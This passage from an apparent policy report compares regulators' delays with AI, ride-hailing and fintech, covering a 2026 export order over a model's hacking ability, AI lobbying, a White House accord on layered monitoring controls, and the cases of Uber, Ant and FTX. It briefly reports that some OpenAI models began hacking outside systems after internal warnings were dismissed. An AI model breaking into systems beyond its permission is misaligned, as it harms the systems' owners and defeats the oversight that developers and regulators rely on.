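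A visible threat helped too. Officials can grasp the danger of code that breaks into a computer much more easily than a gradual risk, such as people relying too heavily on AI. A source told Axios that the government intervened over GPT-5.6 because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Governments may be much slower to act on dangers that are harder to demonstrate.

The demonstration may also have made Fable 5 look more exceptional than it was. Anthropic, which had an interest in the result, found that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5 and rivals' models. In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official also blamed the order on Anthropic's response to the problem. The government issued the order first, then spent the next two and a half weeks reviewing the evidence.

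The oversight gap was longer than the three days between the model's release and the government's response. Anthropic had trained the model before releasing it and had shown advanced hacking ability in Mythos Preview two months before the release. A fast response after a public launch does little about models that a developer is still using only internally.

Acting fast made the government inconsistent. Within two weeks it used a binding order against one company and an informal request to another, although it was worried about the same kind of capability in both cases. The request was also ambiguous about whether OpenAI needed approval. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called OpenAI's Sam Altman to warn against a public release without approval, according to sources cited by Tom's Hardware. Yet shortly before the public launch, a White House official insisted that "no such permission is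 required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called this a "backdoor licensing regime", according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Companies had no published criteria to meet and no way to appeal. Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that the company had refused to supply a model without safeguards against its use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

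Technical evidence seems to have mattered less than access to the president. Transformer reported that CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the order, but that its findings had little influence. The decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders. A process like this can be very quick, but it doesn't ensure that the government will respond as quickly to the next model, or at all.

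### What developers spend on politics

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent less than $300,000 on lobbying the federal government in 2023, according to their disclosures. In 2024 OpenAI spent $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000, and in 2025 each spent about $3 million. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, though that covers everything it lobbies on, including social media and privacy.

The sums spent on lobbying are tiny for companies of this size, even after a tenfold increase in two years. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $3 million on compute about every 40 minutes. A developer with far less money could afford the same lobbyists, so lobbying at this level does not require abundant financing.

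Elections cost more, and much of the money goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest one focused on AI, Leading the Future, has backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It wants a single national policy in place of separate state laws, and said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state elections in 2026.

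Groups that favour regulation started with less money. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards and hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million in all. The companies and investors opposing state rules had an early total of about $190 million, compared with that $20 million. They would still have had two and a half times as much if Public First Action had raised $75 million. These sums were raised or planned about nine months before the November elections, so they do not show what either side finally spent.

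Plentiful financing has helped pay for both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Money from investors and customers allowed Anthropic to make its donation, which supported rules that would bind Anthropic itself. The effect of such money on regulation depends on developers' aims as well as their wealth.

### Evidence that the money worked

Companies that spend large sums do not necessarily influence what governments do. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies supported the provision, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

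The California case is harder to interpret. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Governor Newsom vetoed it, noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Lobbying may have persuaded him, or he may have wanted to protect the state's economy anyway. He also argued that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models and could miss dangerous smaller ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. Industry opposition may have delayed a law by a year and kept several stronger duties out of it.

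In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 companies asked the EU to pause its rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models for two years. The EU left the general-purpose rules on schedule but postponed the main high-risk rules by 16 months, saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The companies got part of what they wanted, but the missing standards would have been a problem even without lobbying.

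The US order is the clearest evidence that economic arguments changed a rule. Trump rejected the first version hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI czar, raised concerns. That account comes from a lobbying firm's memo, BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump himself explained that AI was creating jobs and that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*. Twelve days later he signed an order with a review period one third as long. Nothing in these accounts connects the change to a donation or a lobbying contract, and the prospect of jobs and investment was apparently enough to bring it about.

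Such arguments become more persuasive as the economy depends more on building data centres. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 per cent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. The figure overstates AI's contribution because it includes ordinary computers and software, and because the United States imports much of the equipment. Furman also noted that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries. Still, a president who slows the build-out risks lower growth and a fall in the stock market.

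Abundant financing probably affects governments most through construction. A developer can afford lobbyists even when money is tight, but spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on construction requires investors or a very profitable parent company. Once construction is under way, politicians have their own reasons to protect it, even if developers don't ask them to. In the notation of the oversight gap, the same spending could bring t_c forward and delay t_o.

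The restrictions on Fable 5 show that this protection has limits. Anthropic was one of the best-funded companies in the world, but it still lost its two newest models for almost three weeks. Money may have helped to end the restrictions. Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Their motives could have been economic, but the new safeguards also gave the government a reason to relent.

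### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term he prefers to artificial intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia all took part. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

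1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also prevent models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

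The fourth layer could make a practical difference. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard such warnings directly might have responded differently, though its members would still owe their duties to the company.

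The accord does much less for outsiders. An auditor who confirms that a company's controls work has not necessarily tested what its models can do, and none of the four layers guarantees evaluators a minimum period of access. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Laws might eventually follow, according to the text, but the accord creates no new legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also signed but told reporters the accord was only "a start".

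## What ride-hailing shows about growing faster than the rules

Most governments still have no binding rules for frontier AI, whereas taxis already had many when Uber, Lyft and Sidecar began offering rides through smartphone apps in the early 2010s. In most large US cities, local regulators decided how many taxis there could be, what they charged and where they could pick people up, according to the Institute for Justice (2018), which campaigns for lighter regulation. The new companies began operating without most of the permissions these rules required, and governments usually changed the law to suit them. Investors gave Uber more than $20 billion, although an app for booking cars is cheap to build.

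### Regulatory entrepreneurship

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes companies that enter a business knowing that the law is an obstacle, and that make changing it a significant part of their plan. Most corporate lobbying, by contrast, protects a business that is already legal and profitable. The change can be informal, since a company gains as much when regulators credibly promise not to enforce a rule as it would if the rule were repealed.

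These companies first enter a legal grey area without asking permission. They argue that the officials who wrote the old rules could not have had the new technology in mind. Uber called itself a technology company and said that taxi laws did not apply to it. When French police fined its drivers, Uber paid the fines.

These companies then try to grow too big to ban before regulators respond. Barry and Pollman quote the investor Yishan Wong, who reasoned that the home-rental company Airbnb could establish itself worldwide before governments could debate, pass and enforce new rules for it. On this view, the oversight gap is an opportunity that companies can plan to exploit.

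Finally, they turn their customers into a political force. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait for every car, then directed users to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan that July. In Virginia, Uber sent its users the contact details of a state official who had ordered it to stop. It also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary told the official's department to leave Uber's drivers alone.

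The table sets out the conditions that Barry and Pollman think favour this strategy and how far each depends on money.

| Condition | Why it helps | Part played by money |
|---|---|---|
| New users can join quickly | The company becomes popular before regulators act | Software makes this possible, and low prices speed it up |
| The company can contact its users directly | It can ask them to write to the right official | Small |
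| Users include both rich and poor people | Politicians listen to high earners, and poorer users make sympathetic cases | Small, though low prices attract more people |
| The penalty is a fine, not prison | Breaking the rule is only a cost | Large, since the company must pay |
| The law is local or state law | Change is quicker, and the company can choose where to fight first | A few million dollars go much further than in national politics |
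| Politicians decide, not judges | Popularity counts for more | Moderate, since campaigns and lobbyists cost money |
| Investors accept years of losses | The company can put growth before profit | Large |

Political spending often fails when the spender has no users to support it. One group spent over $20 million on a campaign to legalise marijuana in Ohio and give its own backers the exclusive right to grow it for recreational use, but it lost. Airbnb, by contrast, won a vote on home rentals in San Francisco with $8.4 million and more than 2,000 volunteers, who knocked on 285,000 doors. But popularity did not save Napster, a music file-sharing service with a huge following, which lost in federal court and went bankrupt.

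Kang, in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking*, takes a more favorable view. When a company defies an old rule, the government has to decide whether the rule is still useful, and the public can see what it would gain or lose. Kang adds that this works only if elected officials enforce the rule, because a competitor who sues has no reason to care how popular the company is. Subsidies weaken the argument, because passengers who pay less than a ride costs cannot judge whether they would prefer the new service at its full price.

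### Uber's capital and its legal victories

Uber opened in San Francisco in 2010 and in New York and Paris in 2011. By September 2015 it operated in about 300 cities in 60 countries. The next table compares the money it had raised with what was happening to the rules.

| Date | Uber's funding to date (approximate) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | Less than $2 million | Regulators in San Francisco and California order it to stop |
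| December 2012 | $50 million | California starts writing rules for ride-hailing |
| September 2013 | $300 million | California becomes the first state to create a legal category for the service |
| June 2014 | $1.5 billion | Colorado's governor signs the first state law passed by a legislature |
| July 2015 | More than $5 billion | New York's mayor drops the proposed limit |
| April 2019 | More than $20 billion | Uber files to sell shares to the public, with ride-hailing legal in most states |

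Uber won its first major legal victory before it had raised 2 per cent of this money, so a company evidently did not need billions to get ahead of a regulator. Sidecar and Lyft, which had less money than Uber, were the first to let ordinary people drive passengers in their own cars, in 2012. Uber, which had started with professional drivers in licensed limousines, followed in 2013, and California legalised all three companies' services in a single decision.

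The billions paid for expansion and cheap fares. Uber usually kept 20 per cent of each fare, but Barry and Pollman report that it cut fares in San Francisco and Los Angeles by 25 per cent and covered the difference for its drivers. The passenger then paid $15 for what had been a $20 ride, but the driver still received $16, so Uber lost a dollar before its other costs. Financial figures leaked in 2015 showed an operating loss of $470 million on revenue of $410 million, which means Uber was spending about $2.15 for every dollar it took in.

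*Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023) explains why investors would pay for this. A venture capital fund usually lasts about ten years and depends on one or two investments that grow at least tenfold, so its managers like companies that can grow very fast, even at a loss. Uber could use venture capital to undercut taxis, win most of the market and promise to raise prices later. Its early investors could profit without waiting for those higher prices, by selling their shares to anyone who believed the promise.

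Ride-hailing's share of the combined taxi and ride-hailing market in New York rose from 12 per cent in January 2015 to 76 per cent in February 2020. Uber's revenue from rides grew from $495 million in 2014 to $11.3 billion in 2018, according to a company filing reported by the finance blog Wolf Street (2019). But Uber lost at least $3 billion in each of the three years before it went public, and it made no operating profit until the second quarter of 2023. Its private fundraising came to $15 billion from selling shares and over $6 billion in debt by Wolf Street's count, or around $24 billion in total according to Wansley and Weinstein.

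Wansley and Weinstein probably give Uber too little credit when they argue that it never had a better product or lower costs, since taxi companies developed similar apps. New York had added only about 1,000 taxi licences in 75 years, and people outside the centre often struggled to find a cab. Uber added almost 12,000 cars in four years. Low fares helped attract passengers, but many also wanted a service the old rules had kept scarce.

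### What 40 cities did

*Uber Über regulation* (Tzur, 2019) compared how regulators in the 40 largest US cities responded to ride-hailing companies. It tested a common explanation of regulation, that officials protect well-organised groups with an existing stake in the rules, in this case the taxi industry. Established interests made approval somewhat less likely, but regulators still approved the new companies in 31 of the 40 cities. They rarely enforced the law harshly, even when the companies were operating illegally.

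Tzur explains this by how hard it is to organise people. Passengers each gain only a little from a new service, so they would not normally form a campaign group, while taxi owners have a lot to lose and already have associations. Uber could easily organise its passengers through the app on their phones, and it stood to make money if they succeeded.

The study is good evidence that the strategy worked, but weaker evidence that it worked because of money. Largely the same few companies entered all 40 cities, so comparing the cities cannot show what a poorer company would have achieved. The study also contains fewer than 40 independent tests, because some cities were subject to the same rules. California, for example, regulates ride-hailing at state level, so one decision covered Los Angeles, San Diego, San Jose and San Francisco.

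Regulation also continued after approval. In August 2018, three years after de Blasio's retreat, New York's council limited the number of new ride-hailing vehicles and let the city set minimum pay for drivers. By then the city could hardly have banned Uber, but it could still control the company's growth. *E-Hail Regulation in Global Cities*, by Joshi, Cowan and colleagues, describes 13 cities that are regulating such services increasingly quickly.

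### The campaign for Proposition 22

The clearest use of money to change a law came in California in 2020. A state law, AB 5, took effect that January and made it harder for companies to classify workers as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage or sick pay. In August a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to classify their drivers as employees. Both companies threatened to stop operating in the state, and an appeals court let them keep treating drivers as contractors while it considered the case.

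Meanwhile, Uber, Lyft and three delivery companies put their own law to the voters. Proposition 22 kept drivers as contractors but gave them some guaranteed pay and benefits. The companies spent more than $200 million on the campaign, then a record for a ballot measure in California. Uber contributed nearly $60 million of that. Their opponents, mostly trade unions, spent about $20 million. The companies also messaged customers and drivers through their apps. In November 59 per cent of voters supported the measure. The legislature needs a seven-eighths majority to amend it, and California's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

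Uber lost $6.8 billion that year and could not have paid for such a campaign without investors' money. The campaign cost more than the largest AI super PAC raised in 2025 to spend across the whole country. It is hard to know how many votes the money changed, because passengers had their own reason to vote yes if they expected fares to rise otherwise, and some drivers preferred to remain contractors.

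### Where money did not win

Uber and Lyft had tried a similar campaign in Austin, Texas, and lost. In December 2015 the city council voted to require fingerprint checks for drivers. The companies forced a referendum and spent more than $8 million on it, many times as much as their opponents. In May 2016, 56 per cent of voters sided with the council. The companies spent over $200 for each vote they received, compared with about $20 in California four years later.

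Uber and Lyft left Austin two days after the vote, and smaller services, including a non-profit, took over. A year later Texas passed a state law that overrode the city's rules, and both companies returned. *Teen Safety, Uber’s Protests, and the Democratic Process* criticises Uber for a similar threat to withdraw service in California, where regulators wanted fingerprint checks on drivers who carry unaccompanied children. A company can make this threat only if people would miss its service, and it can carry it out more easily if it has revenue from other cities or money from investors.

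London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence in September 2017, citing how the company reported serious crimes and checked its drivers. More than 850,000 people signed a petition in Uber's support. The company could keep operating while it appealed, and in June 2018 a court gave it a 15-month licence. By then the refusal had led Uber to start reporting serious incidents to the police and limiting drivers' hours. The authority refused again in November 2019 because unauthorised drivers had used other people's accounts for at least 14,000 trips. Uber kept operating during that appeal too, and a court restored its licence in September 2020.

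Uber did leave some other parts of Europe, and elsewhere it gave up UberPop, its cheapest service, which used drivers without professional licences. Courts stopped UberPop in Spain in 2014 and Germany in 2015 after taxi groups sued. France made the service illegal, but Uber suspended it only in July 2015, shortly after police detained two Uber executives. Uber left Hungary in 2016 and Denmark in 2017 because of new laws. In December 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that Uber was a transport company, so member states could regulate it as one. A taxi drivers' association in Barcelona had brought that case, which supports Kang's point about private lawsuits.

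In *The politics of Uber*, Valdez (2022) compared three cities, including New York, and found that outcomes depended heavily on the rules already in place. Governments tried to fit Uber into existing law, which let them shape how it expanded. Uber had much the same money and app in each city, so its funding cannot explain why the outcomes differed. Valdez also found that companies kept undermining and fighting the rules after governments adopted them.

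In China, Uber competed with Didi, which had as much money. Uber was losing about $1 billion a year there when it sold its Chinese business to Didi in August 2016, days after the central government published rules that legalised ride-hailing. Didi later served 377 million people a year. On 30 June 2021 it raised $4.4 billion by selling shares in New York. Two days later China's internet regulator announced a security review and stopped Didi from registering new users. On 4 July the regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi's app.

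The regulator was concerned about data, not taxi licences, and it already had the legal power to act. It fined Didi 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in July 2022 and let it register new users again in January 2023. Existing customers could still book rides throughout, so few people had an immediate reason to complain, and they could not have voted the government out anyway. The government was able to punish Didi even though the company was surely too big to ban.

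### Sidecar and the value of capital

Uber's rival Sidecar offers a rough test of whether Uber owed its success to money or to a better service. Sidecar launched in San Francisco in 2012 and closed at the end of 2015. Slater-Robins reports in *Sidecar, one of Uber's rivals, has shut down* that Sidecar had raised $35 million, Lyft $1.3 billion and Uber $6.6 billion. CIO's *Uber rival Sidecar hits dead end* put Uber's total above $10 billion. Uber had raised roughly 190 to 290 times as much as Sidecar.

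Sidecar's founder, Sunil Paul, said it had led the industry in innovation "despite a significant capital disadvantage", according to *End of the road for rideshare operator Sidecar* (2015). It was reportedly the first to offer shared rides, which Uber later copied. If the services were otherwise equal, money is the obvious explanation for Sidecar's closure. Cheap fares attract passengers, who attract drivers, and more drivers mean shorter waits. A company that can afford cheap fares therefore gains passengers and drivers more easily. Lyft's survival fits this explanation, since it had far less money than Uber but enough to keep subsidising rides.

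But the services were not quite equal. Sidecar let drivers set their own prices and passengers choose their driver, as one of its investors explained in the blog AVC (2014). CIO noted that the choice of driver had not worried Sidecar's rivals. Most people who want a taxi want the nearest one, and Sidecar may have given them a decision they did not want to make. Sidecar's failure could also partly explain its lack of money. Kokalitcheva (2015), in *After Losing the Ride-Hailing Race, Sidecar Shuts Down*, writes that it started well in 2012 but quickly fell behind. Uber had raised only about $50 million by the end of 2012, and investors gave it billions after seeing it grow.

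Sidecar's successor company sued Uber, alleging that it had priced below cost to drive Sidecar out of business. A judge allowed the case to proceed in May 2020, Stempel (2020) reported for Reuters. In August 2021, before the court had ruled on that claim, the company dropped the case for good, apparently after a settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Appears to Settle Last Major Antitrust Challenge by a Rival* (2021).

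Money probably had a large influence on which company won the market, but it had much less influence on whether California allowed ride-hailing, since Sidecar became legal there on the same day as Uber.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Regulators understood Uber almost immediately. They could see the cars, and they ordered the company to stop within months of its launch. Noticing and testing took little time, so nearly all of the oversight gap came from deciding and enforcing. With AI, noticing and testing can take much longer, and ride-hailing is no guide to that part of the delay.

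Capital also played a different role for Uber. It had a working service before it had much capital, so in the notation of the oversight gap, investors did little to bring t_c forward. They helped to push t_o back by paying for cheap rides that made enforcement unpopular. A frontier developer can use capital to do both. OpenAI spent about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Uber in the leaked figures. But part of OpenAI's spending can produce a more capable model, while Uber's subsidies attracted customers who could switch to Lyft when the subsidies ended.

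Uber also needed every city where it operated to tolerate it, because its cars were on the streets. Some cities could refuse while others experimented. A developer can train a model in one place and offer it almost everywhere without asking anyone, so a single city has little power over it. Uber and Lyft asked the Texas legislature to override Austin's rules, and AI companies have still tried something similar by supporting a proposed federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate removed in 2025. Barry and Pollman would have expected a national campaign to be harder to win.

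Chatbots otherwise meet their conditions well. People can sign up in minutes, the company can message them directly, and users come from all income groups. But users can defend only a product they already have, so a model that evaluators are still testing has no customers to complain if its release is late. A government that waits until millions of people depend on the model may face the same resistance de Blasio did. The US government restricted Fable 5 before many customers could have come to rely on it.

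The largest difference is the harm that a late decision allows. Ride-hailing caused crashes, congestion and low pay, and ruined some New York taxi owners who had borrowed heavily to buy licences that once sold for over $1 million. Those injuries and debts were serious and sometimes permanent, but the city could still slow the industry's growth when it acted in 2018. A government that waited three years after a developer published a dangerous model's weights (the numbers a trained model runs on) could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

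## What financial technology shows about licences and capital rules

Taxi regulators mostly dealt with Uber after it had started carrying passengers. Financial regulators often start from a stronger position, because a company may need a licence before it takes customers and may have to risk its own money alongside theirs. Regulators used such powers to stop Facebook's planned currency before it launched. But Chinese online lenders operated for about five years before they faced binding rules, and the crypto exchange FTX ran for three and a half years before a regulator suspended any part of it.

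### Chinese peer-to-peer lending

A peer-to-peer (P2P) platform is a website that matches savers with borrowers, without a bank in between. The business took off in China in 2011 with the government's encouragement and no unified rules, according to Caixin's *Fintech Focus* (2018). By November 2015 more than 3,600 platforms were operating. Most did not need large investors, because a small company could set up a website and lend out the public's money. Huang writes in *Why Did the Peer-to-Peer Lending Market Fail in China* that Chinese P2P lending at its peak was ten times as large as the American market.

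Besides matching lenders with borrowers, many platforms collected savers' cash and promised to repay it even if borrowers defaulted, which exposed them to a bank's risks without a bank's capital. American and British platforms took no responsibility for bad loans and faced stricter regulation, according to Huang's brief. One Chinese platform, Ezubao, collapsed in December 2015 owing 38 billion yuan (about $6 billion) to 895,000 lenders.

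Regulators published their first draft rules at the end of that year, according to Mei's undergraduate thesis (2017). The final version, issued in August 2016, barred platforms from pooling savers' money or guaranteeing loans, and required them to keep customers' funds at a bank. Even so, outstanding loans kept growing until late 2017, when they reached 1.3 trillion yuan (about $200 billion), according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2019). More than 2,000 platforms failed between early 2016 and late 2019. The rules had taken about five years to arrive, and it took another four for the last platforms to close, in November 2020.

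In August 2020 China's chief banking regulator said that savers were still owed more than 800 billion yuan. Police had recovered only about a tenth of that by early 2021, according to Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021). The delay does not explain all of these losses. Some came from fraud that was already illegal, and the crackdown probably caused some honest platforms to fail when frightened savers rushed to withdraw their money.

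### Ant Group's share sale

Ant Group runs the Chinese payment app Alipay, and by 2020 it was also arranging loans for hundreds of millions of people. Its shares were due to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020, in a sale worth about $35 billion, the largest ever. *China's markets welcome homegrown tech* (McGregor, 2020) reported that the expected valuation of roughly $310 billion was higher than that of any of China's four big state-owned banks.

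On 24 October Jack Ma, Ant's controlling shareholder, gave a speech accusing Chinese bankers of a "pawnshop mentality". On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives and published draft rules for online lenders, according to a timeline in the South China Morning Post. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing on 3 November. It said in its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* that Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing because the regulatory environment had changed.

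Caixin's *China Suspends Jack Ma's Ant Group Shanghai IPO After Warning* (2020) reported that the draft rules required online lenders to provide at least 30 per cent of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Ant provided about 2 per cent of the money for the loans it arranged, and banks and investors who bought securities backed by the loans provided the rest. If borrowers failed to repay 10 yuan out of 100, Ant would lose 0.2 yuan with a 2 per cent share and 3 yuan with a 30 per cent share. Ant earned fees for arranging the loans, so it could profit from growth while its funders bore nearly all of the losses.

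*China's fintech giant Ant Financial reined in by politics*, from the German China-research institute MERICS, suggests that Ma's speech may have set off the suspension. But regulators could hardly have written detailed lending rules in nine days, so they were probably already worried about Ant's lending, and the speech may explain the timing more than the rules themselves.

Chinese authorities suspended the share sale quickly but took years to limit Ant's lending. Ant launched its two main loan products around 2015, and its lending grew for about seven years before a limit on joint loans applied. China's banking regulator announced in February 2021 that banks could make joint loans only if their partner put up at least 30 per cent of the money, and the rule took effect in January 2022. Ant also had to move its consumer loans into a licensed finance company, which opened in June 2021 with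 8 billion yuan of capital and later raised this to 18.5 billion.

### How bank capital requirements work

When regulators suspended the sale, they warned that Ant would face the same restrictions on capital and leverage (borrowing relative to capital) as banks, according to Fortune (2020). A bank funds its loans partly with deposits and other borrowing, which it must repay, and partly with capital, which comes mostly from shareholders and past profits. If borrowers default, shareholders lose their money before depositors do. The bank lends out its capital too, rather than holding it as cash.

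Regulators set a minimum for the capital ratio:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

The weights reflect how risky each asset is. A safe government bond may count as zero, while an ordinary business loan counts at its full value. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, sets the basic minimum at 8 per cent, part of which can be long-term debt that absorbs losses. Banks that do not hold a further 2.5 per cent face limits on dividends and bonuses.

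A bank that makes only business loans and has to meet only the 8 per cent minimum can lend $1,000 million using $80 million in capital and $920 million in deposits. If borrowers default on $50 million, capital falls to $30 million and depositors lose nothing. Their money is at risk only once losses pass $80 million.

The same ratio limits growth. To increase its lending by half, to $1,500 million, the bank needs $120 million in capital, so it must first raise another $40 million. If it instead loses $20 million on its existing loans, it has $980 million in loans but only $60 million in capital, enough to support $750 million in loans. It must then raise $18.4 million or cut its lending by $230 million. Because capital has to grow with risk, supervisors don't need to rule on each expansion separately. By contrast, a P2P platform that guaranteed 1,000 million yuan of loans with 10 million of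 its own money would fail as soon as defaults passed 1 per cent.

A capital requirement slows a company much less when investors are eager to fund it. Ant's platform had about 2.1 trillion yuan of loans outstanding in 2020. If they had all been joint loans, a 30 per cent share would have come to 630 billion yuan. The draft rules also capped an online lender's borrowing at five times its own capital, as BOFIT (2020), a research institute at Finland's central bank, explained. Ant would therefore have needed at least a sixth of the 630 billion, or 105 billion yuan, in capital of its own. That was about $16 billion, less than half of what it expected to raise from its share sale. A well-funded lender could have met the requirement and kept growing, while a poorer rival might have had to stop. The well-funded lender's shareholders would still have had much more to lose from bad loans.

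### Libra

Facebook announced its digital currency, Libra, in June 2019. It planned to back Libra with a basket of national currencies and offer it to Facebook's more than two billion users. Facebook had about $55 billion in cash and securities at the end of that year. Its partners included Uber and Lyft, and members initially committed $10 million each, according to Banking Dive.

Politicians objected almost at once, and Congress called Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg to testify. He promised not to launch without the approval of US regulators. In October 2019, two senators warned the payment companies Visa, Mastercard and Stripe that joining Libra could bring closer scrutiny of all their payment business. All three left the project within days. They had large regulated businesses to protect, so they had more to lose than a start-up.

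The project first sought approval in Switzerland, then moved to the United States in 2021 to focus on a dollar-backed currency, according to Central Banking's *Diem confirms sale of stablecoin technology*. The project, by then called Diem, planned to have Silvergate, a regulated Californian bank, issue the currency. In January 2022 it gave up and sold its technology to Silvergate for $182 million.

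In his closing statement, *Statement by Diem CEO Stuart Levey*, Levey (2022) said that a senior US regulator had called Diem the best-designed project of its kind the government had seen, but that federal regulators still made it clear the project could not go ahead. Levey had an interest in presenting Diem favourably, but if his account is accurate, regulators blocked a fairly careful newcomer while other companies' digital dollars stayed on the market. Congress did not pass a law for such currencies until July 2025. Regulators acted before Diem launched, so G was negative in the report's notation, but they acted through private conversations, without a published standard that Diem could have tried to meet.

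### FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange. Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded it in 2019 and moved it from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021, after China outlawed crypto trading, according to MIT Sloan's *Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX* (2024). FTX raised more than $1.8 billion from investors, according to the US securities regulator, the SEC (2022). In January 2022 it was valued at $32 billion, and its backers included the venture firms Sequoia and Tiger Global, Fortune (2022) reported.

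FTX's local company was registered under a law for crypto businesses that The Bahamas passed in 2020. Bankman-Fried was secretly letting Alameda, a trading firm he also owned, use FTX customers' deposits. In early November 2022 the rival exchange Binance announced that it would sell its holdings of FTX's own digital token. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them all. The regulator, the Securities Commission of The Bahamas, suspended the local company on 10 November, the day before the wider group filed for bankruptcy. Its *Securities Commission Statement on Transfer Motion* (2022) describes this as the first action anywhere against an FTX company, but by then the customers' money was gone. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to AP (2026).

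John Ray, who had worked on the bankruptcy of the energy company Enron, took over FTX that week. He told Congress in *Testimony of Mr. John J. Ray III* (2022) that FTX had no reliable financial statements and had mixed customers' assets with Alameda's. Professional investors had not prevented this, though their own money was at stake. Sequoia alone lost $214 million, according to *FTX's VC Backers That Lost the Most* (Clark).

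Two parts of the FTX group came through its collapse in much better condition than the rest. LedgerX, an American exchange for derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else), had to keep customers' property separate, hold enough capital for up to a year of operating costs, and submit to an annual audit of its digital assets. Its customers' property was still there after the collapse, according to *Testimony of Chairman Rostin Behnam Before the U.S. Senate Committee on Agriculture* (2022). In Japan, where the law also required FTX to keep customers' assets separate, the local company reopened withdrawals in February 2023 and was the first in the group to return customers' money, according to Bloomberg's *FTX Unit in Japan Becomes First to Resume Customer Withdrawals* (2023).

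These companies had the same owner as the rest of FTX, so differences in funding probably don't explain the result. It may have helped that both were small and that LedgerX had been supervised since 2017, before FTX bought it. Behnam headed the agency that regulated LedgerX and was asking Congress for more power. The agency had no right to examine the rest of the group and could not see what was happening there.

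Congress has still not given US regulators that wider power. On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 against taking up the Clarity Act, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). The bill would have set the first general US rules for the crypto industry (Nam, *This bill could reshape crypto in America*, 2026).

### What made regulators fast or slow

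| | Chinese P2P lending | Ant Group | Libra | FTX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before launch | None until 2016 | Needed for small-loan companies and for the share sale | Needed in practice | Needed in some countries |
| Dependence on banks | Small until 2016 | High, because banks funded most of the loans | High | Moderate, for customers' deposits in ordinary money |
| Duty to hold capital | None | Light until the rules changed | Never tested | Only in some parts of the group |
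| Regulators' view of the books | Poor | Good by the time of the share sale | Good view of the design | Poor outside the regulated parts |
| Delay | About 5 years to binding rules | About 7 years for lending, none for the share sale | None | About 3½ years, ending in collapse |

The companies' wealth does not predict the delay in these four cases. Facebook was by far the richest and never launched Libra, while thousands of cheap websites spread across China before the government had written any rules for them. Four cases this different are not enough to measure the effect of money, but they show that a regulator can stop a rich company if the launch needs its approval. Facebook also could not organise users against regulators, as Uber did against New York's mayor, because Libra had no users.

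A licence is much less useful if the regulator cannot see the whole business. FTX's Bahamian company had one, but the fraud ran through Alameda and the rest of the group. Oversight through banks is also less useful if the banks miss suspicious activity. China could restrain Ant by giving orders to the banks that funded its loans. FTX also needed banks, and many customers sent their deposits to an account that Alameda controlled at Silvergate. The SEC later alleged that Silvergate had failed to detect nearly $9 billion of suspicious transfers by FTX and related companies.

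### Venture funding and sandboxes

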